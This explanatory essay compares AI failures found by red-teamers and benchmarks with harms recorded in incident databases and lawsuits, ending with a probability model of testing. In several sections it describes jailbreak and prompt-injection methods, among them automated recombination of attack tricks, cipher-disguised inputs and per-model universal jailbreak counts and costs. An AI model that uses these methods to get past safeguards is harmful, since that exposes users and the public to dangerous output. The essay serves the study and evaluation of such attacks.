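# Why the AI failures researchers find differ from the ones that harm users

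## The two records of AI failure

Evidence of AI failures comes from two groups. Researchers, professional testers and outsiders paid for each flaw they find look for faults in AI systems and publish some of the results. Journalists, lawyers, companies and the editors of incident databases document cases in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. The two groups' records follow different rules for adding cases, and a list of the main dangers based on one record would differ from a list based on the other.

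In the summer of 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested how much it would cost to get help with weapons or cyberattacks from four leading AI models. Its toolkit automatically recombined known tricks and sent several hundred thousand prompts (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). A jailbreak is a technique that gets past the safeguards meant to stop a model from producing dangerous output. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. Among 1,000 randomly assembled attacks, Timm, Struppek and colleagues counted 63 universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost about $58.

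A federal lawsuit in New Jersey, by contrast, involves a girl who posted a few photos of herself on social media when she was 14. A male classmate allegedly ran one of them through an app called ClothOff, which removed her clothes and kept her face. The resulting image spread through group chats, as Fox News reported in *Teen girl sues AI company ClothOff over fake nude images*. The boy needed no special technique and bypassed no safeguards. ClothOff's makers advertise it as a tool to "undress anyone", and New Jersey 101.5, a radio station, reported that it had more than 3 million users in November 2024.

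### Failure, harm, hazard and incident

A failure mode is a distinct way an AI system, or the arrangement around it, goes wrong. The definition includes the arrangement to cover cases like ClothOff, where the software runs as intended and the harm comes from its purpose and from who can get hold of it. A researcher-found failure is one first shown by someone who was looking for a failure, whether a red-teamer, an academic, an auditor or a bounty hunter. A field failure occurs in real use and harms, or nearly harms, someone.

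Two organisations that record field failures have published definitions that differ slightly. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a nonprofit, defines an incident as an alleged event in which people, property or the environment come to harm or near harm and an AI system is implicated. Two of its editors, Atherton and McGregor (2026), explain in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that a system is implicated unless the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. They count injury, psychological damage, lost money, a damaged reputation, interference with civil liberties, and political or environmental damage as harm, but not a malfunction that merely annoys a user.

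The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a separate AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of certain kinds:

- injury or damage to people's health;
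- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

In the same scheme, an AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these. The nearest equivalent in the AI Incident Database is the "issue", an alleged harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) traces that category to a backlog of submissions that described real risks but no event.

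Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. If a bank employee stops the victim of a voice-cloning scam just before they transfer money, Atherton and McGregor would class the event as near harm, and so as an incident, while the OECD's wording makes it only a hazard because no harm resulted. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July that year and adopted a working one that includes near misses.

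The incident record tends to leave out events that a built-in safeguard contained. If a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, Atherton and McGregor count the event as a near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, they usually do not, because the safeguard worked as designed. By default, the editors also exclude benchmark failures and demonstrations of security flaws that led to no harm outside the test. If a paper shows that a class of models is open to a theoretical attack, they record it as an issue rather than an incident. These rules create part of the gap between the two records. For example, FAR.AI's 63 jailbreaks of Grok would not become 63 incidents even if every editor had read about them.

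### What researchers produce

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system behave badly to find its weaknesses. It produces a collection of bad outputs, the prompts that caused them and, often, a private report to the developer. Outsiders see only some of this. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises on systems such as GPT-4 and Bing Chat and found public examples of harmful behaviour from only three. Anthropic released a full set of 38,961 attacks from one of them. Where the exercise concerned national security, the developer withheld the specifics as too sensitive.

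A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, so people can compare results across models. For attacks, the score is usually an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of attacked goals, that succeed under a stated procedure. FAR.AI's leaderboard works this way, with 360 harmful requests and three automated graders. Timm and colleagues checked the graders against 600 responses that people had labelled. The graders agreed with the human labels on 89 percent of the responses but missed 23.6 percent of the real jailbreaks, so the resulting scores are less exact than they look.

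Academic attack papers describe methods, such as an algorithm that searches for a string of characters that breaks a model's refusals, or an encoding that hides a request from a filter. Many of them concern prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them as though its user had given them. Such a paper shows that an attack is possible in the paper's test conditions, but not how often anyone tries it.

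A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws that fall within its published rules, so it produces working attacks on whatever those rules cover. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) draws its 28 jailbreaks from submissions to Anthropic's bounty, expert red-teamers at the British and American government safety institutes, and published papers. Nineteen of the 28 use ciphers to disguise the model's inputs and outputs.

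Most of this work studies the model itself. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticizes current practice for focusing on flaws in individual models and overlooking problems that arise when models, users and their surroundings interact. For example, someone who tested only whether ClothOff's model did what the vendor promised would report no fault.

### What the field produces

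An incident database contains short accounts of particular events. Editors assemble these from public documents or, at the OECD, software assembles them from the world's news. The number of entries doesn't show how many articles or victims there were, since one entry can cover many. The AI Incident Database's *Clothoff* page shows 57 reports under a single incident, the circulation of fake nudes at a New Jersey high school. One entry in the OECD's monitor, *AI Deepfake Porn Scandal at US School* (2025), covers at least 60 victims.

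Court filings cover fewer cases in more detail. They link an injury to names, dates and products, and sometimes reveal ownership. In the New Jersey suit, the girl's lawyers named a company incorporated in the British Virgin Islands and two alleged developers who apparently live in Minsk, and they described an earlier case with 21 victims in Spain. These remain one side's allegations until a court rules on them. Lawsuits can also stop yielding new facts. One of the lawyers suing ClothOff told Indicator, a news site, that confidentiality protections restricted what he could say about an earlier case. He added that people facing claims under child pornography statutes invoke their Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, which makes it extremely hard to learn anything from them.

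Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also publish misuse reports about fraudsters, hackers and propagandists they caught on their own services. These reports can include the prompts and the sequence of steps in an operation, which a newspaper can rarely provide. But a company can report only what its monitoring detected, and it chooses which cases to publish.

Usage logs record what people typed and what the system answered. A company that knows how many conversations took place can turn a count of bad answers into a rate, while the editor of an incident database has only the count. But logs seldom show what the user did next, so a wrong answer about a medicine looks the same whether the reader ignored it or acted on it. The big developers' logs also don't cover what happens on specialised apps like ClothOff.

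### How cases get into a record

A selection effect is a distortion that arises because some cases are more likely than others to enter a record. For example, suppose a town logs potholes that residents report to a hotline. Two districts have 100 potholes each, but residents report 60 in the first and only 10 in the second, where few people have heard of the hotline. The log holds six times as many entries for the first district, although the roads are equally bad and every entry is accurate. If the town also sends out inspectors, who keep to the main roads because their manager checks those, their list will differ from the log, and neither will give the true number of potholes. Merging the two would not fix this, because a pothole in a back lane of the second district is unlikely to appear in either.

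For AI failures, distortion of this kind can enter at five steps: search, reward, what follows discovery, exposure and recording.

Search is the choice of where and how to look, and it can change how many failures researchers find in the same model. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 with attacks assembled at random from a stock of tricks, and with 500 attacks that one experienced red-teamer composed by hand from the same stock. Of the handmade attacks, 385 (77 percent) were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3 percent of the random ones.

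Rewards influence which findings people pursue and write up. A bug bounty hunter earns nothing for a flaw outside the program's rules, no matter how many users it affects, and an academic gains little by confirming that a known flaw still exists.

Developers fix some of the flaws they hear about. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them, reasoning that providers patch exact prompts once those prompts circulate widely. A flaw that researchers publish and developers then fix stays in the literature, though it may never hurt anyone.

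Exposure is the number of times a given harm could have occurred. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) observe that when a language model has millions of monthly users, even a small chance of "hallucination", a plausible falsehood, can affect thousands of people. A tester who tries a few hundred prompts may well never see one.

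Recording a harm means making a written account of it, and whether that happens can depend on a single phone call. Belefanti (2026), in *China Spring student accused of creating AI generated photos*, reported in October on a Texas student accused of making explicit images of schoolmates. The television station learned of the case from a parent, who called after her own child told her about it. The OECD acknowledges that its monitor, which relies on news reports, probably captures only a subset of what happens.

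### Four readings of the gap

Suppose researchers have demonstrated a jailbreak many times, but no incident database records a case of it harming anyone. There are at least four possible explanations.

Researchers may have wasted effort on attacks that real wrongdoers do not bother with. Majumdar and colleagues point to evidence that real-world attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. If the effort was wasted, developers could drop their defences against the technique without leaving anyone worse off.

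Successful prevention would also leave the database empty. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers layering safeguards so that the failure of one does limited damage, and finds that the success rates of prompt-injection attacks have declined over time. If these safeguards are keeping the database empty, cases would start to appear once they were removed.

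Researchers may find some flaws before they cause harm. Paeth and colleagues call the issues in their database "incidents waiting to happen". A flaw that does little damage now may do much more once more people know how to exploit it or models become more useful to criminals. In that case the finding is a warning, and the lack of recorded incidents today is only weak evidence against its value.

Alternatively, the harm may already be happening, but its victims do not know an AI system was involved, do not complain, or complain to someone who keeps no public record. In that case, a survey of victims or a careful sample of usage logs would reveal cases missing from the database.

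More than one of these explanations can apply to the same flaw, and the right explanation may differ between jailbreaks and prompt injection. There are also harms that are evident in real use but scarce in the research literature. Researchers may have looked in the wrong place, or they may have found the fault and kept the report private. In a case like ClothOff, there was perhaps nothing for them to discover, because the vendor advertises the harm as the product.

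## How far apart the two records are

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest attempt to measure the gap. It uses the same categories to sort the risks that developers warn about, the risks that researchers warn about and the harms in the AI Incident Database.

### Warnings and incidents in the same categories

The developers' warnings come from model cards, the documentation pages for models shared on the public site Hugging Face. Rao and colleagues collected 461,181 cards in July 2024 and found a section on risks in 64,116. In 52,983 of those, the developer had left the default template unchanged. The 9,668 cards with real content contained 37,401 mentions of a risk. The researchers' risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which lists 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks. The incident database held 869 incidents when the team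 downloaded it in January 2025.

| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | | 27% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 37% | | 24% |
| *The two rows above together* | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
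| *of which security vulnerabilities and attacks* | | 6% | 1% |
| *of which leaks of private information* | | 6% | 7% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The figure of about 40 percent is what remains of the researchers' risks after the other five categories.

Malicious use, mostly fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, accounts for 22 percent of incidents, 17 percent of researchers' risks and 4 percent of developers' risks. Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both have a blind spot here. That is a fair description of the developers, but the researchers' gap is modest. Researchers fall short more clearly on misinformation, whose share of incidents is twice its share of their risks.

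The largest mismatch for researchers is in the opposite direction. Socioeconomic and environmental harms, such as worsening jobs and the centralization of power, make up 18 percent of the risks they identify and 4 percent of incidents. Rao and colleagues call this emphasis forward-looking, because such harms build slowly and are hard to trace to a cause. They may be right, but these data can't confirm it, because harms too slow to make the news would look the same in the table as harms that never happened.

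Attacks on AI systems themselves, the subject of much red teaming, make up 6 percent of the risks researchers identify and 1 percent of incidents, or roughly nine cases. Leaks of private information make up almost exactly the same share of both.

The first two columns count warnings, which can be listed without anyone demonstrating the failure. One developer's entry, "makes mistakes", counts as much in its column as an incident in which a warehouse robot ruptured a can of bear spray and injured workers counts in the incident column. A jailbreak that testers have reproduced a thousand times adds one to the researchers' column if a framework lists it, and nothing otherwise. The table therefore compares expectations with reported harm, which is only a rough substitute for comparing the failures researchers find with those that occur in the field. Copying further distorts the developers' column.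 When Rao and colleagues removed duplicated text, only 2,672 of the 9,668 cards remained.

The labels add some error. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, sorted the developers' mentions and the incidents, while human coders had already labeled the MIT repository. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the repository too, and its labels matched the human ones for 83 percent of the risks. It labeled 32 risks, about 3 percent of the repository, as malicious use when the human coders had not. The gap between researchers and incidents on malicious use is 5 percentage points, so the same error could explain much of it, unless GPT-4o also missed some malicious cases.

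Some of these disagreements have no right answer. The instructions for GPT-4o, included in the preprint of *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, required exactly one category per item. One risk in the repository concerns AI-generated content that spreads false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. GPT-4o filed it under misinformation, and the human coders filed it under discrimination.

### Misuse, deployment or a faulty model

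The categories in the table describe kinds of harm but reveal little about whether the model, its user or the organization that deployed it was at fault, which matters for deciding what to test. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of 499 incidents involving generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. They read and coded each incident by hand, and one could have several causes.

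Malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents, or 40 percent. Hallucination contributed to 56. A lack of robustness against adversarial prompting, the weakness that jailbreaks exploit, appears in 19 incidents, and a failure of safety guardrails in 13. Together, those last two groups cover at most about 6 percent of the incidents. Problems with how developers gathered training data (86) and undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI (80) were more common. Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subject of a deepfake.

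Several causes often had to combine before users were harmed. When lawyers presented invented citations in court, Li and colleagues recorded both hallucination and improper use as causes, because the model made up the cases and the lawyers failed to check them. A hallucination benchmark would measure only the model's error.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, published a larger study in October. It covers 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children, and the coders gave each incident a single primary failure mode:

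- 779 incidents (59 percent) went under deployment and context. In one, Snap's chatbot discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds.
- 297 (22 percent) went under misuse, most of it malicious.
- 196 (15 percent) went under the model's behaviour, with general unreliability far ahead of hallucination.
- 59 (4 percent) went under privacy and the handling of data.

Two coders labelled the same 150 incidents separately before settling their disagreements. Their agreement on failure modes, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.67. Alpha corrects for chance and equals 1 when coders always agree. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions above 0.80 and tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.80, so Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional. The coders had most trouble telling a violation of contextual norms from a breach of governance rules, and improper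 use from malicious use. The first two labels both count as deployment failures and the other two as misuse, so the totals for the four broad categories are probably more reliable than the finer labels.

The rule that each incident gets only one failure mode matters more. At a high school near Baltimore, an AI system that scans for weapons flagged a student's bag of chips as a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The coders classed this as a reliability failure, so it is among the 196. Yet Jiao and colleagues describe the model's error as ordinary and attribute the severity to the school's procedure, under which armed police were called before anyone had checked the image. Under a different rule, the same incident would count as a deployment failure.

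The study's title also goes beyond its data. Jiao and colleagues ran no benchmark on any of the systems. They inferred from where the coded failures occurred that a model can pass every benchmark and still cause severe harm. The inference is reasonable because a test of a model's answers could not have revealed the school's procedure.

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed another set of more than 700 incidents, drawn from the AI Incident Database and other sources. However, it attributed 76 percent of the failures it analysed to flaws in the model, 15 percent to intentional abuse and 9 percent to other technical faults. False or fabricated information was the most common hazard, at more than a third.

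The disagreement comes largely from the rules for including a case. Le Jeune and colleagues, at the company Giskard AI, included only cases with a text chatbot, a published conversation and harm to the organization that deployed the system. If a girl's classmate runs her photo through ClothOff, the case meets none of those conditions. Li and colleagues' data support this explanation. Hallucination was a prevalent failure for systems that produce text, while malicious use was the most common problem for those that produce images, audio and video. A writer could therefore cite the same database to report that most AI harm comes from misuse or that most of it comes from faulty models.

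### Safety filters on real failures

Le Jeune and colleagues also used the field record to test ten moderation systems, which screen messages for unsafe content. They kept 68 harmful conversations and wrote a corrected version of each, in which the chatbot answers properly. They ran the systems on both versions, replaying the conversation turn by turn, as in live use, for systems that could follow one. They measured how many of the harmful conversations each system caught and how often it wrongly flagged a corrected one.

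They report "a significant gap in the protection of AI applications". Judging by the mix of failures, one reason may be that a filter that looks for violence, hatred or attempted jailbreaks has little to detect in a polite but false answer. In one of the costliest cases they reviewed, Google's chatbot Bard gave wrong information in a promotional video, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by $100 billion.

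The test is small and dates from April 2025, so it does not cover the filters on sale today. It also counts only harm to the deployer, mostly damage to reputation. A filter that did badly on it might still protect users well from harms that never damaged a company's reputation. Even so, its test cases come from real conversations, whereas many safety benchmarks start from a list of policies and generate prompts to match.

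### Demonstrations next to real misuse

Most of these studies contain no demonstrated attacks, so they can't show how what red-teamers do differs from what real offenders do. An older Google DeepMind study, *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), can show this within limits, because it includes research demonstrations. It covers 191 cases that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024, and it leaves out accidents.

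The study distinguished tactics that use what a system can already do, such as impersonating a politician's voice, running fake accounts and fabricating evidence, from tactics that attack the system itself, such as jailbreaks, prompt injection and poisoning (corrupting a model's training data). Nearly nine in ten cases used existing capabilities and needed little technical skill.

The breakdown by goal shows a sharper contrast. Of the 37 uses of a tactic in research demonstrations, 28 were attacks on AI systems, compared with two of the 212 uses by all other actors. Those two were a tool that lets artists spoil their images as training data and a chatbot without content restrictions.

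| Who used the tactic | Exploited ordinary capabilities | Attacked the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 9 | 28 |
| Everyone else | 210 | 2 |

Marchal and colleagues warn that jailbreaks may be happening without publicity, and a fraudster who gets past a chatbot's safeguards has no reason to announce it. The figures also describe the tools and offenders of 2023 and early 2024, so they are not reliable evidence about attackers now. They are, however, consistent with the low counts in Rao and colleagues' table and in the study of 499 incidents.

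RealHarm suggests that such attacks may matter more than their number implies. About a tenth of the incidents that Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed involved "operational disruption", in which a user deliberately gets a chatbot to depart from its guidelines, for instance by prompt injection. More of these cases had medium or serious consequences for the company than cases in which the chatbot lost track of the conversation.

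### What developers and companies expected

Model cards are a poor guide to what developers worry about, since many authors leave the risk section blank. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who build software on top of existing models and surveyed 86 practitioners. They then sorted 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database by the concerns raised in the interviews. An incident could fall under more than one concern.

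| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Average importance in survey (of 5) | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable or fragile model | 8 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Contents of fine-tuning data | 7 | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Management of data | 4 | 4.35 | 3.1% |
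| Leaks of private data from the model | 8 | 4.55 | 2.1% |
| Contents of pre-training data | 5 | 4.52 | 0.5% |

Pre-training data is the large body of material a model first learns from, and fine-tuning data is the smaller set used to adapt it to a task.

Gao and colleagues conclude that developers pay too little attention to misuse, but their survey only weakly supports this. All eight scores lie between 4.21 and 4.56, so the respondents considered everything very important, and malicious use scored above unreliability. The interviews show a clearer difference, with 13 of the 16 people raising harmful output and five raising malicious use, but the sample is small.

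The two records differ more sharply on training data. Developers gave its contents some of the highest scores, but hardly any incidents fall under that category. Part of this gap must come from what each group can see. A journalist can report that a hiring tool rejected women, but usually can't examine the dataset behind it. A developer's worry about biased data and a journalist's story about biased output may concern the same failure but be counted under different categories.

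Companies also describe the risks they expect in regulatory filings. Those registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?* (November 2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues compared such filings with incidents. They started with 9,001 incidents and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and found 1,901 incidents for which a company had filed both before and after the event. They sorted risks into 24 types and checked, for each of these incidents, whether the company had disclosed that type of risk.

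In half of the cases (950), the company did not disclose the type of risk before or after the incident. The filings covered 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2 percent of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms: disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem, and the centralization of power. Companies reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents themselves.

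In these filings, companies must disclose risks to investors, so harm to the public belongs there only when it might cost the company money. The filings are therefore not evidence of what companies know. The study also leaves out most of the field, since 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents involved no registered company. OpenAI, which was not among the registrants, had more incidents than any of them except Alphabet.

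Its most useful result for measuring the gap is that the share of incidents whose risk type the company never disclosed fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. For discrimination and toxic content that harmed groups of people or society, the share fell from 85 percent before 2024 to 3 percent since then. Some of that improvement is slight, because almost half of the valid matches rely on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. But expectations can clearly shift within a few years, so Rao and colleagues' figures, which use model cards from July 2024 and incidents up to January 2025, may already be out of date.

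### How much depends on the counting

The size of a gap depends on how fine the categories are. Allmendinger and colleagues tested this on their own data, using the same incidents and filings each time. Companies had missed 50 percent of incidents with 24 types of risk, 42 percent with seven broad domains, and 26 percent when any mention of any AI harm counted as a match.

The same database can also produce quite different totals. Rao and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both downloaded the AI Incident Database in January 2025, and their copies differed by only five incidents. Rao and colleagues put 24 percent of incidents under system safety, failures and limitations, while Gao and colleagues put 50 percent under unreliable or fragile models. The definitions differ a little, but the main reason for the gap is probably that Gao and colleagues allowed several labels per incident. They could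 label a self-driving car that runs a red light while its driver looks at a phone as both unreliable and misused, while Rao and colleagues had to choose one. System failures account for 37 percent of developers' mentions, so developers would seem to worry too much about them compared with the 24 percent figure and too little compared with the 50 percent figure.

Human coders would not remove this problem, because vague categories cause trouble for people as well as language models. Allmendinger and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, to label incidents. On a sample of 100, its agreement with a human coder was 0.92 by Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. That is higher than the agreement between the two people who coded failure modes for the child-safety study, although the tasks differed.

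The studies also don't confirm one another as independent samples would, because all but the DeepMind study drew at least some of their incidents from the AI Incident Database, which depends on what the press covers. Marchal and colleagues, who wrote the DeepMind study, gathered their own cases, but they also searched news sites and social media. The choice of database is also disputable. Jiao and colleagues took 1,143 of their 1,331 incidents from the OECD's monitor, which Li and colleagues had excluded because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader.

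None of these studies measures harm per use. In the child-safety study, malicious use was the primary failure in 228 incidents and hallucination in 47. Because nobody counted how often children received answers from chatbots or how often someone tried to abuse an image generator, these figures don't show how dangerous either failure is on a given occasion. They also don't show how many victims each incident had.

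A proper comparison would follow a single failure mode and record how often testers produced it, how often it harmed someone, and how many opportunities there were for harm. The DeepMind study comes closest because it counts demonstrated and real attacks in the same way, but it doesn't count opportunities for harm.

### Where the records agree

Bias and unreliability are prominent in all the sources compared here. In Rao and colleagues' data, these two and toxic content together make up about four fifths of developers' mentions, two fifths of researchers' risks and half of recorded incidents. In Gao and colleagues' study, unreliable models and harmful or biased output are the most common failures among incidents, and the developers interviewed also raised harmful output most often. Company filings cover most system failures too. The sources still agree when each incident can have several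 labels instead of one, whereas the apparent gap over unreliability disappeared with that change.

Broad categories can make the agreement look closer than it is, because fixing every fault that developers list in a category could still prevent few of the harms recorded there. Under unreliability, developers list limits such as trouble with "texts longer than 128 tokens" (tokens are the word fragments a language model processes), while the incidents include the warehouse robot and the bear spray. Under bias, one model card warns of "biases toward anime female characters", while one incident is a Google image search for chief executives that showed 11 rows of men before the first woman, a Barbie doll.

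## A simple model of why the records diverge

A failure mode enters the research literature when a test triggers it, and it enters an incident database when real use triggers it and someone writes an account. A simple probability model shows how the same failure mode can be prominent in the literature and nearly absent from the databases, even if every tester and editor works carefully. The model uses seven quantities for each failure mode.

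| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| q | chance that one test triggers the failure |
| n | number of tests |
| t | chance that one real use triggers the failure |
| N | number of real uses |
| h | harm each time the failure occurs |
| f | chance that the developer fixes the failure once testers have found it |
| r | recording probability, the chance that one occurrence ends up in a given database |

A single test misses the failure with probability 1 − q. If the tests are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of discovery, meaning that at least one test triggers the failure, is therefore

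1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the developer did nothing, N uses would trigger the failure N·t times on average and cause N·t·h of harm. The developer prevents this only if testers find the failure and a fix follows, which has probability f·[1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]. The expected field harm is what remains:

N·t·h·(1 − f·[1 − (1 − q)ⁿ])

Replacing h by r gives the expected number of field records:

N·t·r·(1 − f·[1 − (1 − q)ⁿ])

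The chance of discovery does not depend on t or N, so it can't show how often the failure would occur in use. The two records are linked only through f, and this link makes them diverge, because the easier a failure is to trigger in a test, the more likely researchers are to report it and the developer is to remove it before it hurts anyone.

A well-known jailbreak may be missing from an incident database because t, N or r is small or because f is near 1. A count near zero doesn't show which of these is the cause.

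### Two failure modes in a billion uses

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests on a system that people then use a billion times. Failure mode A could be a jailbreak that professional testers know how to build but hardly anyone else attempts. Failure mode B could be a false answer about the dose of an uncommon medicine, which is equally rare in tests and in ordinary use.

| | Mode A | Mode B |
|---|---|---|
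| Chance per test (q) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance per use (t) | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance of discovery | 99.996% | 1% |
| Expected occurrences without a fix | 1 | 10,000 |
| Expected occurrences if f = 0.9 | 0.1 | 9,910 |

Testers will almost certainly find mode A, because the chance that all 1,000 tests miss it is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 4 in 100,000. They will probably not see mode B, even though it happens 10,000 times as often as mode A in the field.

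Testers are nearly certain to find mode A, and a fix rate of 90 percent cuts its expected occurrences from one to a tenth, which prevents only 0.9 occurrences. They have only a 1 percent chance of finding mode B, but the same fix rate still prevents about 90 occurrences on average. If both modes do equal harm each time, testing prevents about 100 times as much harm from B as from A.

Equal harm is a strong assumption. If one occurrence of A did more than 100 times the damage of one occurrence of B, the tests would prevent more harm from A than from B. A jailbreak that gives real help with a biological weapon could easily do that much more damage, but one that gets a chatbot to swear would not.

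The incident record would also be weak evidence of whether the fix for A worked. Even without the fix, A is expected to occur only once, so there is a 37 percent chance that it would not occur. The record could also make the two modes look equally common. If journalists report every case of A but only one in 10,000 cases of B, each mode produces one record on average when neither is fixed.

Running more tests helps, but a 95 percent chance of finding mode B would take about 300,000 tests. If tests resemble real use, so that q equals t, and there is one test for every million uses, a failure has to be common enough to occur about 700,000 times in the field for testers to have an even chance of finding it. Testers can improve their odds by raising q for the failures that matter, but they need some idea of which failures those are.

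### Debug testing and operational testing

Software engineers argued about this trade-off long before chatbots existed. One side drew its tests from an operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs and situations a program meets in real use. In the procedure described by *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989), testers choose cases in proportion to how often users will produce them, log the processor time between failures, and continue until they can conclude from a statistical model that failures have become rare enough. In the paper's worked example, after 98 failures in 11 hours of processor time, the testers could be 95 percent certain that the program was failing no more than about 1.5 times per hour. They could not have made such an estimate from a list of 98 bugs alone.

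Musa and Ackerman also allow testers to skip repetitive cases so that failures show up sooner, which they call testing compression. In their example, this doubles the failure rate, so the expected rate in operation is half the measured rate. For a single failure mode, the equivalent factor is q divided by t. It is 1 for mode B and 10 million for mode A, so no single correction would suit a test set containing both. Importance weighting addresses this problem by correcting each case separately.

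The other side preferred debug testing, which hunts for inputs likely to cause failure. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, compared the two approaches mathematically. Earlier comparisons had mostly asked which method was more likely to find a failure. Frankl and colleagues asked which one leaves the more reliable program after the testers have fixed everything they found. They assumed that every fix works, so f = 1. For a program with several failure modes, numbered i, the expected chance that a use fails after testing is

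debug testing: Σ tᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ⁿ

operational testing: Σ tᵢ(1 − tᵢ)ⁿ

(The original uses d for q, q for t and T for n.) Each mode adds tᵢ to the failure rate if all the tests miss it, and nothing if any test triggers it. An operational test is as likely to trigger a mode as a real use is, so tᵢ replaces qᵢ in the second sum.

With only one failure mode and equal numbers of tests, debug testing is better whenever q is greater than t. If the same budget buys more operational tests, for instance because a machine can generate them, and q and t are small, the comparison is instead between q times the number of debug tests and t times the number of operational tests.

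When a program has several failure modes, one testing method can find far more failures than another and still leave the program less reliable. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare". Suppose a program has 100 failure modes, and a debug test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering each of them. One mode causes a failure in one use in 200, and each of the other 99 causes a failure in one use in 100 million. After 500 tests, debug testers will have fixed about 39 modes, but there is a 61 percent chance that they missed the important one, so the expected failure rate is still one use in 330. Operational testers will have fixed fewer than one mode on average, but any mode they fix will almost always be the important one, and the expected failure rate falls to about one use in 2,450.

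The opposite can happen too. In an example from Frankl and colleagues, a program has 20 parts with one failure mode in each, and debug testers divide their tests equally among the parts. One mode occurs in 1 use in 1,000, and a debug test of the right part triggers it 5 percent of the time. The other 19 each occur in 1 use in 10,000, and debug tests almost never trigger them. After 400 tests, operational testers are more likely to have found at least one failure (69 percent, compared with 64 percent for debug testers). But the program fails less often after debug testing, on average 2.26 times per 1,000 uses compared with 2.50, because the mode that debug testers find and remove is almost always the most frequent one.

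This advantage is small and temporary. The two methods are even after about 1,318 tests. After 10,000, operational testing has cut the rate to 0.7 failures per 1,000 uses, while debug testing is stuck at 1.9. Frankl and colleagues concede that the case "appears contrived", and they found no simpler one. They think a debug tester is more likely than an operational tester to be misled by a high count of failures.

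They also derived how testers should divide their attention when the combined chance of triggering some failure is fixed. Testers should never make a rare failure easier to find than a more frequent one. With a single test, all the effort should go to the most frequent failure, and as the number of tests grows, it should spread to rarer ones. By this standard, the testers of modes A and B are wrong to make the rarer mode A easier to find. But Frankl and colleagues deliberately ignored how serious each failure is. If harm were included, t·h would replace t as the measure of importance, and a catastrophic mode A could deserve the attention.

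Debug testing is also the only realistic way to find failures that rare. A thousand operational tests would have a one in a million chance of triggering mode A. This is a good argument for red teaming against catastrophic misuse, and usage data could not refute it. But, as Frankl and colleagues stress, debug testing can't show how reliable the system has become.

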